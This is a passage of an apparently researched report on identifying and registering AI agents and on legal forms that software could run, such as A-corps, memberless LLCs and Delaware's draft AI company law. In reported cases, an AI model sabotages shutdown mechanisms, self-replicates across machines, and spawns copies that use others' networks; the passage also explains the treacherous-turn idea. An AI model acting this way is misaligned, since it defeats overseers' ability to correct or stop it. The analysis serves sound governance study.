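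Skill is only one of three conditions in the review. A system would also need a tendency to use its abilities against human control and an opportunity to do so. The opportunity depends partly on the system's permissions, and the review's examples include starting financial transactions and opening accounts online. A model that cannot use forgery to pass a bank's identity check may not have to if a customer has already given it access to an account.

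People are granting such permissions more often. For its *Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading and analysing data. The classification relied on the publishers' own descriptions, and some tools may have had hardly any users.

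## Proposals to identify and register AI agents

An agent proves that it has permission to use an account by presenting a credential, and most agents use the same kinds of credentials as other software. The simplest is an access key, such as the API key that Dana could create for her agent at Meow. The service carries out requests from any program that sends the key, usually until somebody cancels it.

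A delegated token allows less. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, Dana would sign in to a service herself and approve a particular use, such as reading invoices. The service would then issue her agent a token limited to that use, with an expiry date. The agent never receives her password, and she can revoke the token without changing it. (The card networks' payment tokens are something different.)

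A certificate ties a public key to a name, such as a website's address, and an organisation called a certificate authority signs it. A browser checks that signature and follows a chain of signatures up to a root authority that the browser's maker trusts. It also makes the site prove that it holds the matching secret key. Large companies identify programs on their own networks in much the same way.

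A bank that receives a valid credential of any of these types can conclude that some program holds it and that someone once approved its issue, but the credential would look the same whether it came from Dana's agent, a copy of the agent or a thief's program. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly criticises current protocols because they can establish that an agent has technical authorisation but not who is legally responsible for it.

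### Telling an agent from its copies

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, March 2026) proposes a new kind of company to deal with this problem. It opens with a hypothetical case in which a householder asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the householder that the network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one named in the logs.

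Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems in identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity links an action to a human who can answer for it, much as a bank's identity check does. "Thick" identity sorts software into agents with stable, shared goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Betty and Anna. If Betty misbehaves and Anna always gets the blame, punishing Anna will not deter Betty unless Betty cares about her. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, the law has to penalise both.

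AI agents are harder to tell apart than people, even twins. Someone can copy a model's weights alone, with its instructions, or with its whole memory, and two copies with different tasks may end up competing. A company can gradually replace all of an agent's original model and instructions. Agents built on different companies' models can also work together as one. Observing agents' behavior may not show whether they are the same, because two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

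Models may differ in how they treat their own copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies out of self-interest, though the models may only have been responding to dramatic wording.

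A bank or landlord mostly needs thin identity, so that it has someone to sue. Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity will not be enough as agents become more independent. An owner may be abroad, insolvent or dead, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision an agent makes.

### How an A-corp would work

An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a proposed type of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Owners would normally risk no more than their stake, but courts could hold them liable for more if they underfunded the company, mixed its money with their own or told it to do something wrongful.

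An A-corp would act through a secret key, whereas an ordinary company acts through people whose positions a court can look up. The human owner would give this key to a managing AI, which could then spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager could issue limited tokens to other agents, for example one to inspect network settings and another to authorise purchases of up to $100. Each act would carry a signature, so investigators could trace it from the token to the main key and then to the human owner.

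Nobody would have to count copies under this system. The only legal test would be whether the company's key or one of its tokens had authorised the act. If so, the act would bind the company, which could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its job. Read literally, the rule is harsh because it would bind the company to whatever a thief did with a stolen key, whereas an ordinary company can usually disown a forged signature.

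Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from owning property. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a managing AI would have good reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps that shared control with agents pursuing different goals would lose their assets and close. Each remaining A-corp should then behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

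This prediction comes from economic theory. It has a little support from an online simulation, built by Arbel and colleagues, in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties. But an agent with one task to finish may act without regard to what happens to the company's assets afterwards.

### One payment through the registry

A public registry would list each A-corp with its owners and public keys. It could also record the limits of each agent's authority, such as contracts worth up to $10,000, in one market, until a set date. Suppose Dana's bicycle company were an A-corp and one of its agents asked the bank to pay a parts supplier $80:

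1. The agent sends the payment instruction with the company's registration number and its own token, and signs the message with its secret key.
2. The bank looks up the number in the registry and receives the matching public key and the agent's recorded limits.
3. The bank uses the public key to check the signature.
4. The bank checks that the token is still valid and that an $80 payment to a supplier is within its limits.
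5. If every check passes, the bank accepts the instruction. Otherwise it refuses, as it would if a card payment exceeded the credit limit.

Arbel and colleagues expect each verification to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. They base this estimate on measurements of American broadband, since no such registry exists to test. The estimate is plausible because browsers already make similar checks on websites billions of times a day. Even at 300 milliseconds, an agent that waited for each answer could complete 12,000 verifications an hour, while confirming a person's authority to act for a company can take days of calls and documents.

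The bank would learn only that a permitted key had signed an $80 instruction, not whether Dana had ever heard of the supplier, so it would still need its usual checks on customers. Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps would publicly tie AI actions to known humans. But they also compare the system to credit cards, where the shop ordinarily sees a valid card and the bank keeps the cardholder's details, so other businesses might learn less about the owners than "publicly" suggests.

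### Know Your Agent and AULA

"Know Your Agent" is a loose name for schemes modelled on banks' customer checks. They generally cover an agent's identity (which program it is and who built or runs it), its capability (what it can do and whether anyone has tested it) and its authority (what its principal has permitted). In 2025, the identity firm Trulioo and the payments start-up PayOS proposed a "Digital Agent Passport". The issuer would verify the developer, make any change to the agent's code detectable, and record the user's permission.

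Of the three checks, authority matters most to a bank or shop. Capability matters less for buying cinema tickets than for trading shares, and a capability test result goes out of date when someone changes the model. Gong treats Know Your Agent as one part of governance, along with audit records, ways to refer decisions to humans, and rules on who bears a loss.

*Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes a gap between identity and authority that several established identity organisations are trying to close with verification and human approval. They include GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers; the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for signing in without passwords; and the face-verification company iProov.

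In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A person or company would register each agent and attach a machine-readable mandate to it. Before each significant act, software would compare the act with the mandate, then allow the act, deny it, forward it to another system or refer it to a human.

An organisation using AULA could turn away every unregistered agent, just as a bank turns away customers who will not prove their identity. It could adopt this rule without waiting for a law or for its trading partners. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised.

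AULA and the A-corp differ most in legal status. An A-corp would be a new legal person run by software. AULA leaves every duty with an existing person or company, and an agent set up to act on its own behalf could not register.

### Who would issue the root credential

Each scheme depends on an issuer that everyone else trusts. For A-corps, this would be the state or a body it designates. Under AULA, the registrar would be independent of AI companies and of the firms that deploy agents, and the government would run or accredit the registry. Private Know Your Agent firms have a weaker claim to trust because they may earn their fees from the companies they check. AULA also has a commercial interest behind it, since the company Nooriam develops and maintains its protocols, although *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that an independent standards body could take over.

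A registry of AI agents could be compromised, as web certificate authorities have been. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created hundreds of fraudulent certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. They could act quickly because a few companies control most browsers, and because other authorities could replace DigiNotar's certificates. Businesses would find it much harder to stop relying on a country's only registry of agents.

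Even a trustworthy issuer would have to identify the human behind each agent. Someone who lends their name for a bank account could lend it for a registration too. The disclosure rule for A-corps has this weakness, as did the ownership reports that FinCEN stopped requiring from American companies. A registry would give investigators a name, but little evidence that the named person directs the agent.

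### When someone changes or copies the model

Andon Labs may have switched the model behind Luna while the shop was open. If Luna had been running an A-corp, its registry entry would not have changed, because the company and its key would have stayed the same. Arbel and colleagues intend registration to work this way. A supplier could still sue the same company, but its past dealings with the agent might no longer be a good guide to how the agent would behave.

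AULA would tie the registration to a record of the model's state and recheck it periodically. An unauthorised update could lead to revocation. This should catch more changes, though a company that rents its model from an AI developer may have to rely on the developer to say which version is running.

Copies of an agent can together exceed a spending limit that each one obeys. Suppose 17 copies share a token that allows purchases of up to $100. If each copy makes one $100 purchase, every purchase passes the check, but the total is $1,700. Preventing this requires somebody to keep a running total across all the copies.

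AULA would require each copy to be registered when it is created, under the agent that made it, and would cap spending for the whole group. It would also limit how many approval requests the group could send to the responsible person, and no agent could approve a request from its own copy. But the record of which agent created each copy exists only if the software that starts the copies takes part in the scheme. Organisations using AULA would refuse unregistered copies.

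The two designs also differ in how quickly they could cut off an agent. A bank that looked up an A-corp for every payment would immediately see that a token had been revoked. AULA's credentials work without a live query, which helps if a connection fails, but offline software might accept a revoked credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* does not specify how such software should behave or how long it could rely on old records.

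### Agents that do not register

Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure would not bring every agent into a registry. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and so had no chance to insist that it be registered. Some agents might present false credentials, and some buyers and sellers want anonymity. Other businesses would prefer not to ask whether an agent is registered, and the seller of bicycle prices that accepts payment from any wallet could easily be one of them.

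Arbel and colleagues propose eventually requiring agents that take economically significant actions to be registered, and requiring businesses to check that they are. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki, who has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, worries that companies run by algorithms would move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can impose the rules as a condition of getting things agents need, such as access to American markets or computing power. This argument is convincing for an agent that needs hundreds of chips, but much less so for one that can run on a single cheap server.

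*Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that AULA cannot stop someone from running an open model on hardware outside the scheme. It cites Anthropic's simplified replication tests, in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. Registration would have made no difference there, but it would matter when the copies needed to buy something, because fewer sellers would deal with them as more organisations refused unregistered agents.

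Two unregistered agents could still trade with each other. Registration therefore seems likely to add most where checks are already fairly strong, as with loans, leases and large computing contracts, because those suppliers already want a customer they can sue. Small prepaid purchases would probably change last.

### Whether registration would help software hold resources

Luna can spend Andon Labs' money only while Andon Labs lets it. The AI manager of an A-corp would have a recognised right to use the company's property, and banks and courts would treat its instructions as the company's own. Unlike an agent with only a wallet, the manager could rent premises, borrow and sue. The proposal would remove several obstacles that keep software dependent on a cooperative human.

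Arbel and colleagues reply that capable agents would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways. The state could fine an A-corp, seize its assets or dissolve it. A lawful way to gain resources would also make breaking the law less attractive, and other A-corps that profited from trade would have reason to resist any that threatened that trade.

These replies are somewhat convincing for an agent that misbehaves early, but less so for one that obeys the law until it is strong enough to stop obeying, because obedience would let it accumulate property. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that their proposal alone solves this problem.

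They also respond to the objection that AI systems would end up controlling much of the economy. They argue that without A-corps, a few AI companies may collect most of the gains from automation. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could bar A-corps from critical sectors. This assumes governments could still tax and regulate A-corps that had become essential to the economy.

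Human ownership is another check, since an owner could take the profits as dividends and close the company, but it works only if the owner is paying attention. An owner like Dana, who had stopped reading what her agent sent her, might be content to leave a profitable company alone.

AULA carries less of this risk because it treats the agent as property with an identified owner. Even so, a bank that trusted the registry might give registered agents higher limits than it gives unknown ones, and those agents would then control more money without any change in their legal status.

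### What is in use

The systems that companies can use today are much narrower than the proposals.

| System | What it identifies | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access keys, OAuth tokens and web certificates | The holder of a secret or token | In everyday use |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent and its human sponsor within a company | Commercial product |
| Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform | An agent and what its deployer lets it reach | Launched in September |
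| Estonia's AI ID codes | An AI agent | In testing |
| AULA | An agent, its mandate and the person responsible | Simulations under way, with no results yet |
| A-corp registry | A company, its owners and its keys | Proposal only |

Commercial products for identifying AI agents mainly help a company manage its own agents. Nvidia's platform, for example, combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). Each company that uses the platform sets its own policy, so an outsider cannot use it to find out who is legally responsible for an agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no national digital identity scheme yet covers AI agents, although a draft law in Vietnam would extend electronic identity to software.

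In the United States, the main official project belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its draft concept paper from February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposes adapting existing identity and access systems to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper addresses how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that work with little supervision.

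The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since released a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In August it began a series of blog posts with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which continued on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST does not appear to have issued a finished standard for agent identity.

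On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The guidelines explain how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens securely (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). Following them should make stolen tokens rarer and easier to cancel, but it would not show a bank who is directing an agent that holds a valid token.

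Other standards bodies are working on different parts of the problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between the main web and internet bodies than one might expect. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A bank that receives a request from an unfamiliar agent still has no general registry to check.

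## The American company with no members

An A-corp would need a new statute, and humans would still own it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already lets software direct a company that nobody owns. He proposed the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), and lawyers have argued about it since. If Bayern is right, a substitute for legal personhood is already available for a filing fee.

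A limited liability company, or LLC, is a common form for small American businesses. Its owners, called members, create it by filing a short certificate with a state. Creditors can normally claim only the company's assets, not the members' own. An operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. It is a private contract, and state governments generally don't ask to see it.

Members of an LLC can write its operating agreement almost however they like. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, suggests that an LLC could copy the structure of the United States government, with two chambers and independent judges. Software already has some legal effect in ordinary companies. If an agreement says that a program will calculate each owner's pay, a court will enforce the result even if no human follows the calculation in detail.

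### Bayern's argument

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) contains the fullest defence of the idea. The argument has four premises:

1. One person can form an LLC and be its only member.
2. The operating agreement can commit the company to whatever a particular program decides, as long as a court could verify what the program decided.
3. The company can own the program and the computer it runs on.
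4. The only member can then leave without bringing the company to an end.

Bayern concludes that the company would go on owning property, making contracts and suing people as the program directed, with no member left to change the agreement.

The company, not the program, is the legal person, and the program would do what members or managers ordinarily do. It would not have to be very capable. Bayern mentions a simple service that brokers cloud storage. The program would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that does not respond to a lawsuit can lose by default. The state could still regulate, sue or dissolve the company.

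Hardly anyone disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own a computer. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues defend the premise that a company can follow a program with their "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Agreements and programs both specify what will happen in given circumstances, so an agreement can adopt a program's output as the company's own act. Work by the law professor Lauren Scholz suggests that such an agreement might be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a founder could make this one as definite as necessary. Most of the dispute is about whether the last member can leave.

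### The 90-day rule

More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under this statute, a company dissolves after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". This appears to defeat the argument, since the software would have at most 90 days before the company dissolved.

Bayern replies that the 90-day limit is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. The limit is not on the model statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. An official comment from 2013 describes the grounds for dissolution as defaults, except for dissolution by a court or by the state. On this reading, a founder could replace 90 days with 50 years or remove the limit.

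New York gives the last member's representative 180 days, "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", to agree to continue the company and to bring in a new member. Bayern treats the quoted phrase as explicit permission for a long gap without members. But an agreement that set the period at a century would defeat the provision's purpose of finding a replacement. Virginia's statute supports Bayern's argument better, because it lets a company start without members and sets no default time limit for replacing the last one.

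A dissolved company continues to exist during a winding-up period, which can last years. In that time it collects debts, sells property, pays creditors and can still go to court. Bayern notes that a program could direct even this stage. That would be of limited use to software meant to run a continuing business, since the purpose of winding up is to close the business.

### Two companies that own each other

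Bayern describes a second version that avoids the 90-day rule. A founder forms two LLCs, A and B, whose operating agreements both defer to the same program. The founder makes A a member of B and B a member of A, then leaves both. Each company always has a member, so the limit for memberless companies never applies.

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) calls Bayern's reading of the New York and model statutes "questionable" but accepts that this pair would work. Delaware's corporation law stops a subsidiary from voting its shares in its parent, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. According to Bayern, LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and neither company would need to vote anyway. The pair fits the wording of the statutes better than a company with no members does, but it looks more contrived because tracing the owners leads back to the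 first company.

A company can also have powerless members. In one of Bayern's examples, a company has 1,000 members who barely know each other, and 990 of them must agree to any change. A more realistic company might have four members who all support the project and have agreed that only a unanimous vote can override the program. A bank that checked these four would find real people with genuine documents, even though they had given up most of their power to intervene.

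An ordinary sole member keeps that power. If Dana were the only member of the bicycle company, she could by default rewrite its operating agreement at any time and take the profits. Software would have control of the company only as long as she allowed it.

### Whether courts would enforce the arrangement

The lawyer Matthew Scherer wrote the main legal criticism, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). As Bayern reports it, much of it relies on definitions. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern points out that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for a period without members. The model statute also allows "shelf" companies, which lawyers form before they have any members.

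Scherer also noticed that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which might imply that a manager must be human. This is weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies for decades under statutes with similar wording.

Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but it is harder to answer the objection that legislators never intended to create companies without humans, and that courts would reject such a result as absurd. Bayern doesn't claim that legislators were thinking of software. The reply is that company law has often accepted forms that once seemed strange. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the British courts recognised what was in effect a one-man company, although many people believed that Parliament had not meant to allow one. American lawyers still had similar doubts about one-owner corporations in the 1930s. The comparison is limited, because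 a one-owner company still has an owner whom a court can question and give orders to.

Bayern also argues that any challenge would come too late. Suppose a company controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and sue. Bayern asks what harm they have suffered, and whether a court would really return the house to the seller and let her keep the money.

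That is a good reason not to undo the sale, but a weaker reason to leave the company alone. A court could uphold the purchase, declare the company dissolved, and have someone sell the house and pay the creditors. An unpaid creditor or the state would also have a clearer claim than the neighbours.

Bayern's 2019 essay cites no court ruling on a memberless company run by software and no working example of one. Bayern expected the policy questions to stay open until "we see the structures in practice". Because operating agreements are private, such a company could exist without outsiders knowing.

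LoPucki tested whether a Delaware corporation needs human directors by forming BA 230 Corporation under a certificate that gave it no board and made BA 230 LLC its manager. Delaware accepted the filing. This is weak evidence of what a court would decide, since a filing office mainly checks that the paperwork is in order, and a human law professor was behind both companies. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, instead reads corporate law as requiring a corporation's managers to be human, while other types of firm can have companies as managers.

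### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki agrees with Bayern that such companies are possible but thinks humans should not allow them. LoPucki calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify that algorithm.

The company would give the software a legal identity. Without one, the software could hold data to ransom and receive payment in bitcoin, but it could not lease a building, open a bank account or sue. It might pretend to be a human, but somebody could always discover that the person did not exist or was someone else. A company is a real legal person, and businesses are used to dealing with whichever employee speaks for it.

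LoPucki expects that removing humans would make these companies more ruthless, because there are usually things even an unscrupulous owner won't do. Police could not imprison anyone for the company's decisions, and there would be no owner whose friends or relatives could shame them into changing course. Such companies could also multiply easily. LoPucki found that in some places forming a company took as little as an hour or cost as little as $70, so a court that closed one copy might leave several others running. LoPucki therefore predicts that algorithmic entities would be most successful in crime.

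People might set up companies with no members for harmless reasons. LoPucki mentions a charity that would follow its donor's instructions more faithfully than human trustees do, and Bayern and colleagues imagine an archive that preserves the web indefinitely. Others might set one up out of curiosity, or to escape liability for what their software did later.

Bayern responds that software can already do all of this with one willing human, so removing the human adds little danger. How strong this argument is depends on what the human does. Andon Labs reads Luna's logs and overrules it, and an empty company would have nobody to do that. Once Dana stops reading what her agent sends her, she restrains it hardly more than an empty company would. But she could start reading again, and the police could find her. LoPucki is right that a memberless company loses both safeguards.

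In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a Personless Corporation that buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. He argued that its legal status would barely change. Reyes (2021), who retells the story in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, thinks the law should settle the matter separately for each AI system by looking at how it is built and used.

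Rhee would have the law allow AI managers, but only in private firms that are not corporations, because corporations can do more damage. Rhee's conditions include federal registration and reporting, enough capital to justify limited liability, and rules for removing an AI manager. A memberless LLC formed as Bayern describes would not have to meet any of these conditions, and nobody inside the company could remove the program.

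### Why one permissive state is enough

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers, wherever it does business. A Virginia LLC that trades in Ohio still follows Virginia's rules on membership. Courts adopted the doctrine so that companies would not face conflicting demands from different states. If one state accepted memberless companies, the doctrine would probably require the others to recognise them.

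LoPucki argues that the usual description of the doctrine makes it sound too harmless. The state of formation also decides who may create a company, what they must disclose and whether a human must take part in running it. People in other states must accept these choices.

States also have a financial reason to be lax. Fees and taxes on companies supplied 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that introduced stricter rules would lose some of this income, and the unwanted companies could register elsewhere and still trade in the state. Existing companies can also change their state of registration without moving their offices. LoPucki concludes that competition makes it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies.

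Events since 2018 partly support this. LoPucki thought a federal law requiring companies to disclose their owners was unlikely to pass, and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1 per cent chance. Less than three years later, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act. A national rule can evidently overcome competition among the states, though the Treasury later undid most of this law by exempting American companies.

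The doctrine still lets Ohio tax the Virginia company, sue it, seize its property in Ohio and punish it for breaking Ohio's laws. States generally make outside companies register and name someone to receive legal papers, and LoPucki accepts that a state can exclude such companies as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce. California and New York also apply some of their own company rules to businesses from elsewhere. LoPucki doubts that these rules would affect an algorithmic entity much, because they mostly concern relations among shareholders and directors, and it would have neither in any real sense.

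The doctrine also does not require private parties to deal with the company. An Ohio landlord may have to accept that a memberless company exists, but can still refuse to rent to it.

### British, German and Swiss law

Other countries' laws are stricter. LoPucki examined eight foreign jurisdictions, including China, India and the Cayman Islands, and found that all of them required a company to have a member or shareholder from the start. Bayern and colleagues had examined three European countries more closely in 2017.

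| Legal form | Can it exist without members? | Must a human hold a post? |
|---|---|---|
| American LLC, under the model statute | For 90 days, or longer if Bayern is right | No |
| British limited liability partnership | Perhaps for a time | No |
| German limited company (GmbH) | Only temporarily, on the prevailing view | Yes, a director |
| Swiss company | No | Yes, a director or managing officer |
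| Swiss foundation | Yes, it never has members | Yes, at least three trustees |

The British limited liability partnership comes closest to the American LLC. It needs two members, but both can be companies, and their agreement could adopt a program's decisions. If both members left at the same moment, no rule would automatically close the partnership. But a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and it could not file valid accounts because members have to approve them. The registrar might eventually strike it off the register. Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over such an arrangement and thought the partnership would be more stable if its members stayed.

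German lawyers have argued about companies without members since 1915. One can arise by accident, for example when a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Most scholars think such a company can exist only until somebody dissolves it, and a main reason is that it has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could now make them. Germany would still require a human director.

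Swiss foundations never have members, so a foundation might run software that maintained a public archive. But it would need human trustees, and a government authority would supervise it permanently. Swiss companies have a different safeguard, because a director who left every decision to software might be personally liable for those decisions. That gives directors a good reason to watch what the software does, unless someone else has agreed to cover the loss.

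Requiring a human director does not ensure that the director is in charge. LoPucki describes a trade in nominee directors who act on instructions, and cites reports of two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships, far too many for anyone to supervise. The requirement still gives courts a person to summon, which an American LLC may lack.

### Laws for decentralised organisations

The closest legal form that legislatures have enacted is for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that pools money and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, usually by a vote of its token holders. The programs then carry out the result.

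When a DAO has no recognised legal form, courts have to decide what it is. In 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which had offered illegal trading in cryptocurrency. The court treated it as an unincorporated association that a regulator could sue. The regulator had delivered the legal papers through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post on its online forum. In another case that year, a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed that the token holders of a related DAO were partners, which could make them personally liable for its debts.

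DAO company laws mainly protect members from this risk. Vermont's 2018 statute, an early example, lets LLCs arrange their governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". Bayern cites it as evidence that legislatures are moving towards giving software more authority.

Wyoming followed in 2021 with a law that let a DAO register as an LLC. The original version allowed either members or an algorithm to manage the company. An algorithm could do so only if somebody could update the underlying programs, and a DAO would dissolve if it took no action for a year. Amendments in 2022 appear to have removed the purely algorithmic option and left management to the members, who may use programs to help. Tennessee and Utah have also passed DAO laws. In 2024 Wyoming added a form for non-profit DAOs that needs at least 100 members.

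These laws give software a formal role in running a company, as Bayern says, but they offer little support for a company with no members. A DAO usually has many human members who want limited liability, and Wyoming requires its programs to be updatable. Software could still gain influence over a DAO if members stopped voting or let their own agents vote for them. Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI addresses software managers more directly.

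### What the company would still need

Once formed, a company still needs other institutions before it can do much. States generally require an LLC to have a registered agent, a person or firm with a local address that accepts legal papers for it. Many firms sell this service cheaply and ask few questions. But an agent can resign if nobody pays it, and the state can dissolve a company that has no agent, misses its annual report or does not pay its fees. Even on Bayern's reading, the operating agreement cannot override the state's power to dissolve the company.

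The company also needs a federal tax number to open a bank account or employ anyone. Since 2019 the Internal Revenue Service has required most applicants to name a "responsible party", who must be a human with a tax number of their own. The company must report any change to that person within 60 days. If the founder was the responsible party and then left, the company would have no obvious successor to name.

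Federal tax rules pose another difficulty because they classify an LLC by whether it has one owner or at least two, and have no category for a company with none. Bayern's two LLCs that own each other might each fit the one-owner category, although working out who owed the tax would be awkward.

A bank's control test presents a similar problem, because a memberless company run entirely by software would have no person it could truthfully name as being in control. It could hire a human manager, but that person would either have some real control or be named without having any.

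Older evidence suggests that banks were a stronger barrier than the firms that set up companies. LoPucki describes a 2011 experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 such firms for a company and a bank account without providing certified proof of identity. Seventeen were willing to form the company without independently confirming who he was, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous account. The sample was small. The experiment also predates the beneficial-owner rule for American banks, so an anonymous account is probably harder to get now.

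Software with a self-held cryptocurrency wallet would not need a bank. If it also controlled an LLC, it could spend money from the wallet and use the company to sign contracts and sue suppliers that failed to deliver. But American courts generally require a company to appear through a lawyer, so the software would have to find one willing to take its instructions.

Withdrawing the software's authority would be harder than in an ordinary company. Andon Labs can cancel Luna's card and switch it off if it misbehaves, but nobody inside a memberless LLC has the right to do so. A cloud provider could still suspend the program's server, a bank could close its account, and a court could dissolve the company and appoint someone to wind it up. That person could collect the company's bank balance and sell its house, but not recover money from a self-held wallet without the key.

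## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

Bayern's memberless LLC depends on an unusual reading of statutes written for ordinary businesses. Delaware officials have drafted a law specifically for companies run by software, and it would require these companies to always have an owner. The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) and at first confine it to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected businesses can get exemptions from some rules. The bill was still a draft on 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

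The work began with a joint resolution in 2025. The Delaware Department of State acknowledged in *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) that a sandbox "requires actual legislation to become reality". The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan to develop the idea, while the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, formed a separate group to work on the structure. The principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do.

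### Getting into the sandbox

Suppose Dana's bicycle company were a Delaware LLC and wanted an AI agent to run a separate business trading in used parts. The company itself would have to apply, because the sandbox is open only to organisations formed under Delaware law, not individuals. It would describe the business and its risks, disclose any convictions or investigations involving key staff, and list the state rules from which it wanted exemptions. It would also need a plan for ending the trial early, including how it would promptly stop the agent from doing anything unauthorised.

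The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, would act as Sandbox Administrator and have ten business days to review the application. A committee would normally decide within 30 days of filing. Its ten voting members would be the Secretary, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists appointed by the Governor, and two people appointed by the Secretary. Approval would require six votes. The Governor also appoints the Secretary, so the Governor would choose seven of the ten voting members, either directly or through the Secretary.

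A state agency could refuse an exemption from any rule it administers, and the committee could not overrule the refusal. But nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant.

Once approved, Dana's company would file a certificate naming the AIC, its single member (the bicycle company), its registered agent and its purpose. The certificate would have to state that an AI agent runs the business, and the AIC's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. The AIC would then receive a registration number and have 24 months to complete the trial.

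Before dealing with a trading partner, which the draft calls a counterparty, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that a liability shield applies, that Delaware does not endorse the business, when the trial is expected to end and where to complain. Counterparties must be organisations. Taken literally, this would let an AIC like Andon Market buy candles from a wholesaler but not sell them to individual customers. A counterparty that went ahead after the disclosure would be agreeing to bring any dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which would be inconvenient for a small supplier in Ohio.

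### An AI agent as manager

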